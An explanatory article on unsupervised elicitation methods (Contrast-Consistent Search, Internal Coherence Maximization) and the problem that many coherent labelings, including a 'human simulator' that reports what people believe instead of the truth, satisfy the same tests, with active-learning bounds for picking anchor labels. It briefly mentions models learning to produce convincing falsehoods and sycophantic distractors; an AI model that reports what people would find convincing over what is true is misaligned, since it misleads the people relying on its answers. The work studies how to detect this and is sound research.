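# Choosing which examples to label when several coherent labelings disagree

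## What a coherent labeling is, and why there are several

Unsupervised elicitation methods try to get correct answers out of a language model without showing it any. Researchers developed them for questions that people cannot reliably check. In the usual kind of training, people label examples or rate outputs, and the model also learns their mistakes. Training on human text teaches it common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can teach it to produce false text that raters find convincing. A large model may still contain the information needed to answer correctly, and these methods try to extract it.

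These methods rely on the fact that true answers fit together. A *labeling* assigns true or false (or some other class) to every example in a dataset. A *coherent labeling* scores well on a test of how well its labels fit together. In the simplest test, a statement and its negation must get opposite labels. The methods search for a coherent labeling in the hope that it is the true one. But many labelings pass the test, so someone has to supply a few correct labels to pick out the true one, and some examples are far more useful for this than others.

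### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS trains a *probe*, a small classifier that turns a model's activations into a label, without changing the model's weights. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text.

CCS starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes each question $q_i$ twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and once with "No" ($x_i^-$). The two versions form a *contrast pair*, and exactly one of them is true. CCS runs the model on both and records the activations $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

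These two sets of numbers differ for an uninteresting reason as well as an interesting one: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, CCS subtracts from each "Yes" version the average over all "Yes" versions, and likewise for "No":

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

The probe then maps each normalized activation to a number between 0 and 1, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and training sets $\theta$ and $b$. The aim is for $p(x)$ to be the probability that $x$ is true. With no labels to fit, training minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

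$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything minimizes it. The confidence term penalizes that probe by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. The loss needs both terms, because a probe that outputs 0 for everything minimizes the confidence term. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the loss for that pair is 0.05.

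To choose the final label, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", $\tilde p(q_i) = \frac{1}{2}(p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-))$, and checks whether the average exceeds 0.5. In the example, the average is 0.85.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the model directly and balancing its answers between the two options. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. They also put absurd questions and answers before each question. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like evidence that CCS recovers something other than what the model would output, but a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so it is unclear how the prefix worked.

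It is also unclear how much the loss contributes. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% by using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between the two activations in each pair vary most. The research group EleutherAI later pointed out that this is less of a coincidence than it seems, because PCA on contrast pairs also favors a form of negation consistency. The variance of a difference grows when its two parts are negatively correlated, so PCA favors directions where a high score for "Yes" goes with a low score for "No".

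### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches over the labels directly, without using the model's activations. ICM needs a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text, and a set of unlabeled claims that the model can mark True or False.

The main part of its score is *mutual predictability*. For each example $x_i$ in a labeled dataset $D$, ICM hides the label $y_i$, puts the other labeled examples in the prompt, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the hidden label. It then adds up the logarithms:

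$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

This sum is high when all the labels look like applications of one concept that the model already has, but it can also be high when every label is the same. ICM therefore subtracts $\mathcal{I}(D)$, a count of contradictions between labels, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being marked true. The total score is $U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$, with the weight $\alpha$ between 20 and 50 in the experiments.

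No computer can try every labeling of a thousand examples, so ICM searches step by step. It typically starts by giving eight examples random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. ICM keeps any change that raises the score, and keeps a change that lowers the score by $d$ with probability $e^{-d/\tau}$. The "temperature" $\tau$ shrinks during the search, so ICM accepts many changes that lower the score early on and almost none later.

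Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty; honesty is more harmless than lying; hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code; writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. There are sixteen ways to label these true or false, and requiring opposite labels within each pair leaves four. Mutual predictability favors the two that treat honesty and correct code alike, which are exact opposites of each other. The model's existing idea of harmlessness decides between those two, because the model assigns "honesty is more harmless" a higher probability of being true than false.

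The table shows test accuracy in percent for Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels, Llama 3 models trained on reference labels, and a CCS probe at its best layer.

| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging math solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 (ground truth) | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 (ground truth) | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better of two replies (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowd workers) | 53.0 |
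| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 (ground truth) | not reported |

On the blog posts, five human annotators were about 60% accurate, so here the model outdoes the people who would otherwise label its data. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies during training, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained on production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. ICM's accuracy stayed at chance when the task was to prefer whichever poem mentioned the sun, a rule that corresponds to nothing in how the model judges poems.

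In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM matter. Their baseline, a prompt containing a few randomly labeled examples, closed 53–93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labeled ones. They then used the model's predictions as examples for the next round and enforced logical consistency, without scoring mutual predictability directly. This closed 83–100% of the gap, and 91–99% of the corresponding gap when they fine-tuned the model.

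The follow-up gives other reasons to be less impressed by the original numbers. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA groups answers by their ground-truth labels, so one obviously false answer can reveal the labels of the rest of its group. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. When they increased the training set from roughly 2,000 examples to 30,000, correct labels began to outperform the unsupervised methods they tested.

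If random labels produce most of a model's improvement, the information must come from somewhere other than the labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that it comes from pretraining. In this theory, methods like ICM search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers that the pretrained model finds most probable *jointly*. This works when the model's probabilities approximate the process that generates the correct answers well. Where human text is consistently wrong about something, there is no obvious reason to expect the most probable set of answers to be true.

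### Why coherence does not single out one labeling

A labeling and its reverse are equally negation-consistent. Swapping $p(x_i^+)$ and $p(x_i^-)$ leaves both terms of the CCS loss unchanged. If the example above had given 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the loss would still be 0.05, but the answer would be the opposite. Swapping the probabilities for every question therefore reverses every answer without changing the loss. This is the *sign ambiguity*, and PCA has it too, since the direction it finds is equally valid pointing either way.

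Evaluations of these methods usually resolve the ambiguity with ground-truth labels. Burns and colleagues report whichever orientation scores higher on the test set. EleutherAI orients its probe using AUROC on labeled examples (the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect). The "unsupervised" accuracy figures therefore include one bit of supervision, the choice of orientation.

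A richer test could in principle supply that bit. Burns and colleagues suggest taking two statements that the probe puts in different classes. One must be true and the other false, so the statement "both are true" must be false, and the class the probe assigns it to is the false one. This requires a model that evaluates conjunctions properly. ICM's constraints can also break the symmetry. If a math problem comes with three different wrong answers, reversing all the labels marks three incompatible answers as true. For pairwise comparisons like those in Alpaca, though, the reversed labeling satisfies the rule as well as the original does.

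Other rival labelings remain even when the sign is right. Someone who believes that bulls are enraged by the color red will call that claim true and its negation false, and will reject the conjunction of the claim with anything they think false. Their answers are coherent even though some are wrong, and any self-consistent speaker's answers also form a coherent labeling. The most important rival is the *imitation labeling*, which marks as true whatever people would say is true. A system that answers this way is called a *human simulator*.

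Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that CCS can find a speaker's opinion. To each film review they added a line stating that a character called Alice thinks the review is positive, or that she thinks it is negative, chosen at random. CCS and the other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's stated opinion and did badly on the review's actual sentiment. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's line matches the one in the proposed answer.

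That explanation is harder to apply to a subtler version of the experiment. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes still reproduced her wrong answers on companies, while performing relatively well on everything else. The probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA and clustering mostly identified the correct topic.

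More recent methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, every method except some combinations of PCA probes still gave answers that matched political leaning more closely than correctness. Canavan and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly label by whichever feature is most salient to the model. Which coherent labeling such a search returns depends on the model and the data.

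Researchers disagree about how many rival labelings there are. Burns and colleagues motivated CCS with the claim that few features in a language model are likely to satisfy the consistency properties of truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect more, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe makes internet text easier to predict. Each such representation is a *truth-like feature*, a quantity inside the model that obeys the same consistency rules as truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter tests to remove the silliest distractors but leave the beliefs of simulated speakers. The bull example suggests they are right that those beliefs would remain, since no purely logical test can rule out mistaken beliefs that are consistent with one another.

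### A running example

Take an invented pool of 1,000 statements and three labelings of it. T marks a statement true if it is true. H marks it true if most people believe it, so H is the imitation labeling. S marks it true if it has a pleasant tone. (S may seem too silly to count as coherent, but Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-no feature of the questions can achieve the best possible CCS loss.)

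T and H differ on only 20 statements, the popular misconceptions and the unpopular truths. Someone who mistook H for T would get 98% of the labels right and might be satisfied with that. S differs from T on 500 statements, including 10 of those 20.

Because of the sign ambiguity, the reverse of each labeling is also coherent, which adds not-T, not-H and not-S. These six labelings make up the *candidate set*, the coherent labelings still under consideration, called the version space in learning theory. An *anchor example* is one that someone labels with the ground truth to decide among the candidates. Every candidate that gives it a different label is eliminated. Unlike ordinary training data, an anchor does not have to teach the model the task.

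What an anchor removes depends on where it falls in the pool:

| Type of statement | Number in pool | Candidates removed | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, H and S all agree | 490 | not-T, not-H, not-S | T, H, S |
| T and H agree, S differs | 490 | not-T, not-H, S | T, H, not-S |
| T and S agree, H differs | 10 | not-T, H, not-S | T, not-H, S |
| H and S agree, T differs | 10 | not-T, H, S | T, not-H, not-S |

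Any first anchor removes exactly three of the six candidates, because it rules out one member of each pair of opposites. But 980 of the 1,000 possible anchors leave H in place.

The *disagreement set* consists of the examples on which at least two remaining candidates give different labels. An anchor from outside this set cannot eliminate any candidate. At the start, the set is the whole pool, because T and not-T differ on every example. If T, H and S remain, it contains 510 statements and excludes the other 490. If only T and H remain, it contains the 20 statements that most people get wrong.

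## How the rival labelings are found

The running example began with a complete list of candidate labelings. Nobody has such a list for a real model, so anyone who wants to label the examples on which the rivals disagree has to find the rivals first. Most work on this uses probes, which take little compute to train many times.

### Restarting the search

CCS starts from random values of $\theta$ and $b$, so different random seeds can lead to different probes. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran CCS ten times on each dataset and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The runs found roughly the same direction where the probes were accurate. Roger counts a similarity of 0.4 as high, which is fair in spaces this large because two random directions in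 1,024 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues used 50 seeds and sometimes got two distinct groups of probes, each following a different feature. Restarting reveals a rival labeling when, as here, two features are about equally easy to find. If one is much easier, every run returns it. Ten runs have a 60% chance of missing a rival that only 5% of runs find, and fifty runs have an 8% chance. Burns and colleagues reported only the run with the lowest loss, which hides this variation.

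Changing the prompt can also change the labeling. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues compared a plain prompt, one that asked for literal answers free of common myths, and one that gave the same instructions to a "Professor Smith". For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy was higher with either set of instructions than with the plain prompt, especially for PCA and clustering. The differences were less systematic in other models. Farquhar and colleagues see this sensitivity to the prompt as a weakness, since the theory gives no basis for choosing one prompt over another, but it is useful for finding rival labelings.

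Switching between methods is less productive. CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. (Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of examples.)

### Searching again after the first result

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS work, proposed a more systematic search that finds one low-loss feature, then looks for another that is decorrelated with it, and so on. Roger tested a version called Recursive CCS, based on an idea of Nora Belrose's, in which each new probe must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first probe averaged 92% accuracy and the second 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds.

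Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features. Burns replied that the 20 directions might all sort the statements into the same two groups, which would make them equivalent for finding truth. This happens in a toy example of Roger's, where every true statement is at the point $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ and every false one is at $(-1, -1, \ldots, -1)$. Each coordinate separates true from false perfectly, and the coordinates are perpendicular, but they all give the same labeling.

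The first two probes are wrong on 8% and 9% of the examples, so their labelings differ on at most 17% of the examples and possibly on as few as 1%. Roger does not report how often the probes disagree, so the experiment shows that there are many good directions but not how many different labelings they produce.

Perpendicular directions are also not quite what Burns asked for. Two probe directions $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular when $v^T w = 0$, but the probes' outputs are uncorrelated when $v^T\Sigma w = 0$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the toy example, all the coordinates are perpendicular but their outputs are identical, so requiring uncorrelated outputs would remove these duplicates.

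A search that starts from T and requires zero correlation would also exclude the most important rival, H. In the running example, T and H agree on 98% of the statements, so if each marks half of them true, their correlation is 0.96. The search can return S, but S differs from T on half the pool and is easy to rule out anyway. A milder pressure to disagree, such as the one the DivDis method uses to train several classifiers at once, would suit this case better.

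### Taking several principal components

PCA produces several labelings at once, one from cutting each component at zero. The components are ordered by variance, their directions are perpendicular, and their outputs are uncorrelated. In early experiments, Burns found that when the first component was not a good direction, the second often was. Farquhar and colleagues plotted the top three components for prompts containing a distractor, and in several of the plots the same data can be grouped either by the distractor or by the correct answer.

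However, a single component may not match any labeling. Suppose a model stores T and H along two perpendicular directions, as +1 for true and −1 for false, with half the statements true under each. The first principal component is the sum of the two, with a variance of 1.96, and the second is their difference, with a variance of 0.04. The sum gives the shared label on the 980 statements where T and H agree, but is zero on the 20 where they disagree. Only the difference separates T from H on those 20, and it is zero everywhere else.

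Adding the two components recovers T and subtracting them recovers H, so a search has to try combinations of components as well as each one alone. It also has to keep a component that explains only 2% of the variance and could easily be mistaken for noise.

### Merging duplicates and reversals

All of these searches can return many more probes than labelings. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes by the cosine similarity of their directions and by the AUROC that a probe trained on one task reaches on another.

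AUROC is more useful here than cosine similarity because the aim is to check whether two probes give the same labels. Cosine similarity can be misleading because perpendicular directions may represent the same concept. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), for example, treats several perpendicular directions, and every combination of them with non-negative weights, as a single concept of truth.

The most direct way to test whether two probes give the same labeling is to run both on the whole pool and count matching labels. If nearly 100% match, the probes are duplicates, and if nearly 0% match, one is the reverse of the other. Reversals are bound to turn up because of the sign ambiguity. The method in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which starts from pairs known to contain one true and one false statement, also leaves the sign undetermined. A labeling and its reverse can share an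 entry in the list, with the sign left blank until it can be set using an anchor.

Overall accuracy can't always determine a probe's sign. In the experiment where Alice answers wrongly about companies, half the texts were about companies, so a probe that copies her is about 50% accurate overall whichever sign it has. Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose each probe's sign using only the texts on other topics.

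Deciding how much agreement makes two labelings duplicates is harder. Two noisy copies of T can easily disagree on more than 2% of statements, which is more than T and H do. Merging all labelings that agree on 95% of the pool would delete H. It helps to look at where the probes disagree, because noise should fall on different statements from one run to the next, while T and H disagree on the same popular misconceptions every time.

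### Whether the list is short

Burns was optimistic about enumeration because of two hypotheses. One is that a language model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. On a random question, it may help the model to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would call it true. It probably doesn't help to represent whether Bill Gates would call it true, unless the prompt brings him up. The other hypothesis is that something like CCS can find all of these features. Burns guessed that choosing among them would then take only one to three bits of information.

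Farquhar and colleagues reject this because they expect a model that can play many roles to represent many characters' beliefs. The characters may also share a lot of accurate knowledge and differ only on a few topics, so their labelings would overlap in complicated ways.

The list of coherent labelings could be long even if the model has a small number of features rather than one for every character. A model might store beliefs in groups, such as claims that one political party accepts or claims about a particular religion. If it can reverse each group independently, 30 groups give $2^{30}$ coherent labelings, over a billion. Whether real models store beliefs this way is an open question.

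The experiments with Alice are weaker evidence against Burns than they may seem, because each prompt describes Alice, and Burns expected a model to represent a particular person's opinion when the prompt calls for it. A better test would be to look for rival labelings that nobody put in the prompt, as in the tests on political statements described below.

### Why the search needs a restriction

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss by itself cannot shorten the list at all. Their first theorem takes any function $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and defines a probe by

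$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe's final prediction is $h(q_i)$. The proof works for any yes-or-no property $h$, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. For 1,000 questions there are $2^{1000}$ such functions, and each gives a loss of zero.

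The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any target labeling, another probe with the same loss produces that labeling. The new probe keeps the original probabilities wherever they already give the target label and replaces each $p$ with $1-p$ everywhere else. For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and its consistency term stays at 0.01. The theorem uses a corrected confidence term that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, because the original term favors outputs near 0.

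A candidate set that contains every possible labeling of 1,000 statements does not help in choosing anchors. Even after 999 correct labels, two candidates remain, and they disagree about the last statement. The search therefore has to exclude most labelings using a criterion other than their loss.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems prove that the probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. CCS searches only for labelings that a probe can read along one direction in the activations. This is a serious restriction with enough data, but it may exclude almost nothing on a small dataset. The activations of GPT-J, an open model trained only to predict text, have 4,096 dimensions, and 1,000 contrast pairs give only 2,000 activation vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent except for the dependence created by subtracting the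 averages, a linear probe can produce any labeling that uses both labels, with a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Roger found signs of this kind of overfitting. A probe that outputs 0.4 for everything has a loss of $0.4^2 + (0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.2$, and trained CCS probes sometimes did worse than that on new pairs. Roger recommends more data or stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights. It also makes sense to add a labeling to the candidate set only if its probe has a low loss on pairs it was not trained on.

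Another option is to search only among the features that the model itself uses. Hänni argues that some convoluted concept will always satisfy whatever rules one writes down, whereas the concepts a model has learned are more likely to be natural. No one had a reliable way to list a model's features when Hänni wrote, so in practice the search still runs over all directions. Hänni also suggests adding rules, such as requiring "Q" to be true whenever "P" and "P implies Q" are both true. Because language models may misread "implies", it might be safer to start with simple combinations of claims, such as ranges for the heights of famous buildings. Hänni's group had not yet tested these proposals.

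Researchers most often restrict the candidates by salience, usually without deciding to. They keep the labelings that the search finds first or most often, or those with the highest variance. The resulting list is short, but it may not include the true labeling.

### Tests with a known distractor

Farquhar and colleagues tested how a feature's salience affects which labeling unsupervised methods find by adding features to the prompts. They put "Banana" at the end of a random half of the prompts for classifying film reviews and "Shed" at the end of the rest. With Chinchilla, the methods classified the reviews well on the original prompts but did no better than chance once these words were added. PCA and clustering mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

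Results differed on other tasks and models. When Chinchilla had to name the topic of a text, the correct answer dominated the first principal component and the added word dominated the second. PCA did well, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less distracted by the added word. In the original T5, every unsupervised method was near chance on the topic task, although a linear probe trained on correct labels could solve it. A list of labelings based on salience would therefore have missed the correct one.

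Alice's stated opinion was a stronger distractor. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and in Chinchilla the CCS probes followed her opinion instead of splitting into two groups as before. Restarting the search would not have found the review's real sentiment, but plots of the principal components showed it as a division within each of the two opinion groups. One mention of Alice's view was enough to redirect the probes in Chinchilla and the original T5, while the instruction-trained T5 required several.

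In the experiment on companies, PCA mostly found the correct topic, but its plot still showed four clusters, which a classifier could divide either by the correct answer or by Alice's. The first component can therefore be highly accurate even when the other components contain a rival labeling.

Canavan and colleagues ran similar tests on a wider range of methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to each GSM8K math problem, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was more correct. In each experiment, they added one feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair.

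| Added feature | How it marks a solution | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor's stated answer agrees with it | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | It has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Stays within 5 points |
| Tense | It is in the past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most salient to the model. That explanation is plausible, but they infer the salience from the damage, so the result is not an independent test of it.

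Their other tests use rivals that were already in the data. The political statements mentioned earlier come from LIAR, a dataset built from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method gave answers that matched leaning better than correctness, so most methods answered the same question whichever one the prompt asked. In Civil Comments, a set of comments from a news site, the competing labels were toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, nearly every method's answers matched toxicity about as well or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples.

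These results are the better evidence that a search can miss the intended labeling in ordinary data. They don't show that there are many rivals, since each test involves only one known rival.

Combining datasets can also create rivals. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, CCS separated the math from the politics. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they add that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct. They also attribute the poor results on detecting malicious computer commands partly to answer length. Someone compiling a candidate set could add labelings like these by hand, without searching for them.

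### Combining candidates and using easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many candidates instead of choosing one. They took 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the top principal components, and added up their weighted scores. In one version, each new probe got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. This keeps reversed probes from canceling out the others, but it also favors whichever labeling most of the probes share.

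The other version set the weights using correct labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. A probe's weight was proportional to $e^{A/0.1}$, where $A$ is its AUROC on that task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one at chance (0.5). A probe that was wrong nearly every time got almost no weight, even though reversing its answers would have made it highly accurate.

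Ensembles of principal components avoided the political rival on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Rescaling the probes to equal variance worsened the results on the professor test. Canavan and colleagues also tried to remove a salient feature before the search, using an existing technique that groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately. This did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the professor test.

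Two more probes were trained on the easy labels, one with ordinary supervision alone and one with the CCS loss as well. Both still followed political leaning on LIAR. The supervised probe's one clear success was on the malicious commands. When at least 99% of the unlabeled training examples were safe, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8B model, it reached only 0.67.

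The choice of easy task helps explain the failures. People know which of two numbers is larger, so the true answer matches the answer people would give, and labeling these comparisons cannot separate T from H. The comparisons also have no political leaning, so labeling more of them does little to rule that feature out.

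## How many labels are needed to single one out

Suppose a search has produced $N$ different labelings. Assume for now that the intended labeling is among them and that every label someone supplies is correct. A computer can easily get the candidates' own labels by running every probe on the whole pool, but ground-truth labels are hard to get. The number of ground-truth labels needed to find the intended labeling depends partly on $N$, but often much more on where in the pool the candidates disagree.

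### The lower bound

A true-or-false label has two possible values, so $k$ labels can come back in at most $2^k$ ways. Each candidate predicts one particular sequence of answers, and labels cannot separate two candidates that predict the same sequence. There must therefore be at least as many sequences as candidates:

$$2^k \ge N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \ge \log_2 N$$

Choosing each statement based on the earlier labels does not remove this limit, because a plan with at most $k$ labels still has at most $2^k$ possible outcomes.

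The running example has six candidates, and $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$, so any plan must allow for three labels. Suppose the first statement labeled is one on which T, H and S agree. Its label removes the three reversed labelings. The second could be a statement on which H and S agree and T differs. If T is the intended labeling, this label removes H and S, and the search ends after two labels. If H or S is intended, the label removes T, and a third label decides between H and S. When all six candidates are equally likely, this plan takes 2.67 labels on average, and no plan for six candidates can do better.

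Three statements are also enough if someone sends them all to an expert at once. For example, they can use one on which T, H and S agree, one on which only S differs, and one on which only H differs. Each of the six candidates then has a different sequence of answers.

### Labeling the most even split

*Generalized binary search* turns the lower bound into a method. As Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, describes it, each candidate $h$ gives a statement $x$ the value $h(x) = +1$ for true or $-1$ for false. If $C$ is the set of remaining candidates, the next statement to label is the one that minimizes

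$$\left|\sum_{h \in C} h(x)\right|$$

This sum is zero when half the candidates vote each way. Someone labels the statement, which eliminates every candidate that voted the other way, and the procedure repeats until one candidate is left.

If some candidates are more plausible than others, each candidate $h$ gets a weight $\pi(h)$, and the method picks the example that splits the remaining weight most evenly. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, calculates how much of that weight a label removes on average. Let $p$ be the share of the remaining weight on candidates that label the example "true". With probability $p$ the label is "true" and removes the other $1-p$, and with probability $1-p$ it is "false" and removes $p$. The average is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for an even split but only 18% for a 90-10 split.

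Weights can change which statement the method chooses next. Suppose T, H and S remain, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A label on one of the 490 statements where only S differs removes 32% of the weight on average. A label on one of the 20 statements where T and H differ removes 48% on average, so the method chooses from these, which are the popular misconceptions and unpopular truths. With equal weights, both kinds of label would remove the same amount on average.

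The method works best when the candidates have a natural order. Suppose a probe has given each of 1,000 statements a different score, and only the cutoff between false and true is unknown. The 1,001 possible cutoffs each give a different labeling. Labeling the middle statement removes about half of them, and repeating this step on those that remain identifies the right one with ten labels, which matches the lower bound.

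In general, though, the most even split now may leave uneven splits later. Finding the best complete plan is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that is fast on every large problem. Dasgupta proved that the greedy rule, always taking the most even split, cannot be too far from the best plan. If the best plan takes $Q^*$ labels on average, the greedy rule takes at most

$$4Q^* \ln\frac{1}{\min_h \pi(h)}$$

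With equal weights this is $4Q^*\ln N$. The idea behind the proof is that if a plan with a low average exists, some statement must remove a substantial amount of weight, and the greedy rule picks a statement at least as good. The difficult part is showing that this stays true as the candidate set shrinks.

The guarantee is of little use for short lists. Each label from the disagreement set removes at least one candidate, so choosing any examples from that set takes at most $N-1$ labels. For eight candidates that is seven labels, while the formula gives about 25 even if $Q^*$ is only three. The formula starts to give a smaller number than $N-1$ at about 140 candidates.

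*A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) improves the greedy rule's guarantee for equal weights from a factor of order $\log N$ to one of order $\log N / \log Q^*$, and proves that this is the best possible guarantee for the rule up to a constant factor. The guarantee is therefore stronger when even the best plan needs many labels. For example, if the best plan needs about $\sqrt{N}$ labels, the greedy rule needs at most a constant multiple of that number, however large $N$ is.

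The greedy rule can do worse when the weights are very unequal. Dasgupta constructed sets of $2n+1$ candidates, one of which carries half the weight, where the best plan averages fewer than three labels and the greedy rule averages at least $n/2$. With 41 candidates, the greedy rule therefore averages at least ten. Someone with a short list of candidates can avoid this problem by using a computer to compare complete plans. Statements that split the candidates in the same way are interchangeable, so eight candidates require considering at most 128 kinds of statement, whatever the size of the pool.

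### When each label removes one rival

Sometimes no good split exists. Dasgupta gives an example with $m$ statements and $m+1$ labelings. The first labeling, $L_0$, marks every statement false. Each of the others, $L_1$ to $L_m$, marks one statement true, with $L_i$ marking only statement $i$ true. If $L_0$ is the intended labeling, the label for statement $i$ rules out only $L_i$, so all $m$ labels are needed, which is $N-1$ for $N$ candidates.

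The all-false labeling makes the example easy to follow, but T could take its place, with each rival wrong about a different statement. Farquhar and colleagues worry about similar rivals, suggesting that a very capable model might represent an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the point in question. A model could use such a representation to reason about what would follow if it were wrong. If they are right, a model could contain many labelings that agree almost everywhere and have to be ruled out one at a time.

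The average number of labels needed is only about half the worst case. If all 1,024 labelings in a set like this are equally likely, the search takes about 512 labels on average, against a lower bound of 10. Accepting a small error helps more, but Dasgupta notes that a similar example still requires a number of labels proportional to $m/k$ if the answer may be wrong on up to $k$ statements. A labeling that is wrong about one statement in 1,000 does little harm if only the pool matters, but it could be wrong more often on statements outside the pool.

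Most of the labels in this example are used to check the answer. Someone could guess $L_0$ at the start and be right, but would need every label to be sure. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2011) makes the general point that finding a good classifier can take far fewer labels than verifying that it is good.

Nowak gives a condition that rules such cases out, using two quantities. The first, $c^*$, measures how lopsided the candidates are. It is zero if there is some mix of statements on which every candidate votes "true" exactly half the time. The second, $k$, measures how gradually the votes change across the pool: it must be possible to step from any statement to any other so that at most $k$ candidates change their vote at each step. Generalized binary search then finishes within

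$$\left\lceil \frac{\log N}{\log(1/\lambda)} \right\rceil \text{ labels, where } \lambda = \max\left\{\frac{1+c^*}{2},\ \frac{k+1}{k+2}\right\}$$

With $c^* = 0$ and $k = 1$, 1,024 candidates take at most 18 labels.

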